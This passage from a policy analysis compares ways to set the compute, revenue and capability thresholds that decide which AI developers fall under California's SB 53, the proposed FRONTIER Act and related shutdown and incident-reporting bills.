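If lawmakers want to cover only the leading models, the threshold has to rise with the compute used in the largest training run. A law could, for instance, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that compute. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that about 15 new models a year would qualify in both 2026 and 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay roughly the same.

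The threshold would depend heavily on one company's training run. If Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, were the largest model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If Sacks is right that leading models take about 10^27, it would be 10^26, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below. A developer that trained one enormous, inefficient model would raise the threshold and exempt its competitors' models from the rule.

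To set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, the regulator would also need to know that run's size, and California collects no compute totals. Publishing the threshold would reveal the size, since anyone could multiply by ten. Setting the threshold once a year would at least let developers plan, because otherwise a competitor's secret training run could change their duties in the middle of their own runs.

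### Who the California and federal proposals would cover

California published its recommendations for further legislation in November 2026, and accounts differ on who they would cover. The Governor's press release describes baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing at every stage of development. Wiblin says the same standards would apply to every large frontier company. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by the Anadolu news agency, also refers to major developers of advanced models.

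The narrower description is more plausible. Under the press release's wording, a five-person company that fine-tunes an open model for dentists would have to hire an independent tester before, during and after the work. The state would also have to license far more evaluators than exist. Wiblin notes that there aren't yet enough to audit every leading developer in depth.

None of these accounts mentions a new compute threshold. If the Legislature adopts the standards without changing SB 53's definitions, the new duties would probably apply to developers with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million. The requirements for shutdown plans and outside evaluators would then depend on a test that McCandlish has called too high. Some of the new duties, such as the quarterly report on how a company uses its computing power, would fit a company-based definition better.

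The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature, which returns on 7 December, acts on them. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has endorsed the proposals on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin points out that Becerra didn't mention the cap on computing power for automated research.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, was published on 10 November and covers how to carry out SB 53 and similar laws. It lists which companies the law should cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk "for years to come". Its summary refers to companies, although the law starts from a model's compute. Cuéllar, who worked on the report and led the state's 2025 expert group, has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser on the report, has since joined OpenAI.

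The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, has more than one trigger. It uses the 10^26 threshold and copies much of SB 53, including its requirements for published safety frameworks and incident reports. According to thezvi, its full licensing scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. This follows the principle Heim and Koessler set out, since a high compute total alone brings only the lighter duties. The bill would also give the government an emergency shutdown power, enforced by a new under secretary at the Commerce Department.

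Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would require AI companies to report incidents and faults to the government, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Companies would also need a formal response plan, with steps ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Lieu argued that the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to hold back Anthropic's models because it had no better power. The coverage doesn't include a compute figure or any other definition of the companies covered.

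An incident is stronger evidence that a model can do something dangerous than any estimate of its training compute. But a requirement triggered by an incident comes too late to prevent the first accident, and it depends on the developer noticing and reporting what happened. The bill would still need to define an AI company, because otherwise a small firm with a faulty customer-service chatbot would have to write a shutdown plan.

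Two other proposals are harder to classify. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, a note by the law firm DLA Piper, the June draft that Obernolte and Trahan released before the FRONTIER Act required outside audits of frontier developers. The News International reports that John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, has drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but doesn't describe the bill's trigger.

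### The options compared

The table rates each option on four things a regulator would want from a trigger. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| | Known before training | Hard to evade | Cheap to check | Stays current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed 10^26 threshold** | Yes | Partly; efficient training and distillation get under it | Yes for the developer, harder for the state | No |
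| **10^25 for large developers** | Yes | Better, but small companies are exempt | Yes, once the law defines AI revenue | For one or two years, then needs revision |
| **Company size alone** | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes for large companies; small ones are exempt | Yes, with the same definition | Mostly; dollar amounts need adjusting |
| **Capability test** | No | Partly; a developer can hide abilities or decline a voluntary test | No | Yes, if testers keep updating it |
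| **Number changed by a regulator** | Yes, with enough notice | Same as a fixed threshold | Same as a fixed threshold | Only if the regulator acts |
| **Number that falls by formula** | Yes | Better over time | Yes, but covers many more developers | Only if the formula has the right rate |
| **Fixed distance from the largest run** | Only if the regulator sets it in advance | Partly; one huge run raises it for everyone | No; needs every developer's total | Yes for the most compute-heavy models, not for danger |

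A size condition and a capability test work fairly well together. The size condition can be checked early and can determine which companies must protect their weights and submit models for testing. The test results can then determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework comes close to this, but adds the 10^25 threshold as a further condition, which exempts large companies that have only small models.

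A small company that distils a dangerous model from a stronger one would still escape the thresholds, because it has little revenue, spends little on research, and may use far fewer than 10^25 operations in training. If it published the weights, the government could download and test the model, but anyone else could download it too. The EU could at least impose duties on the company afterwards by designating the model individually, while SB 53 contains no similar power.
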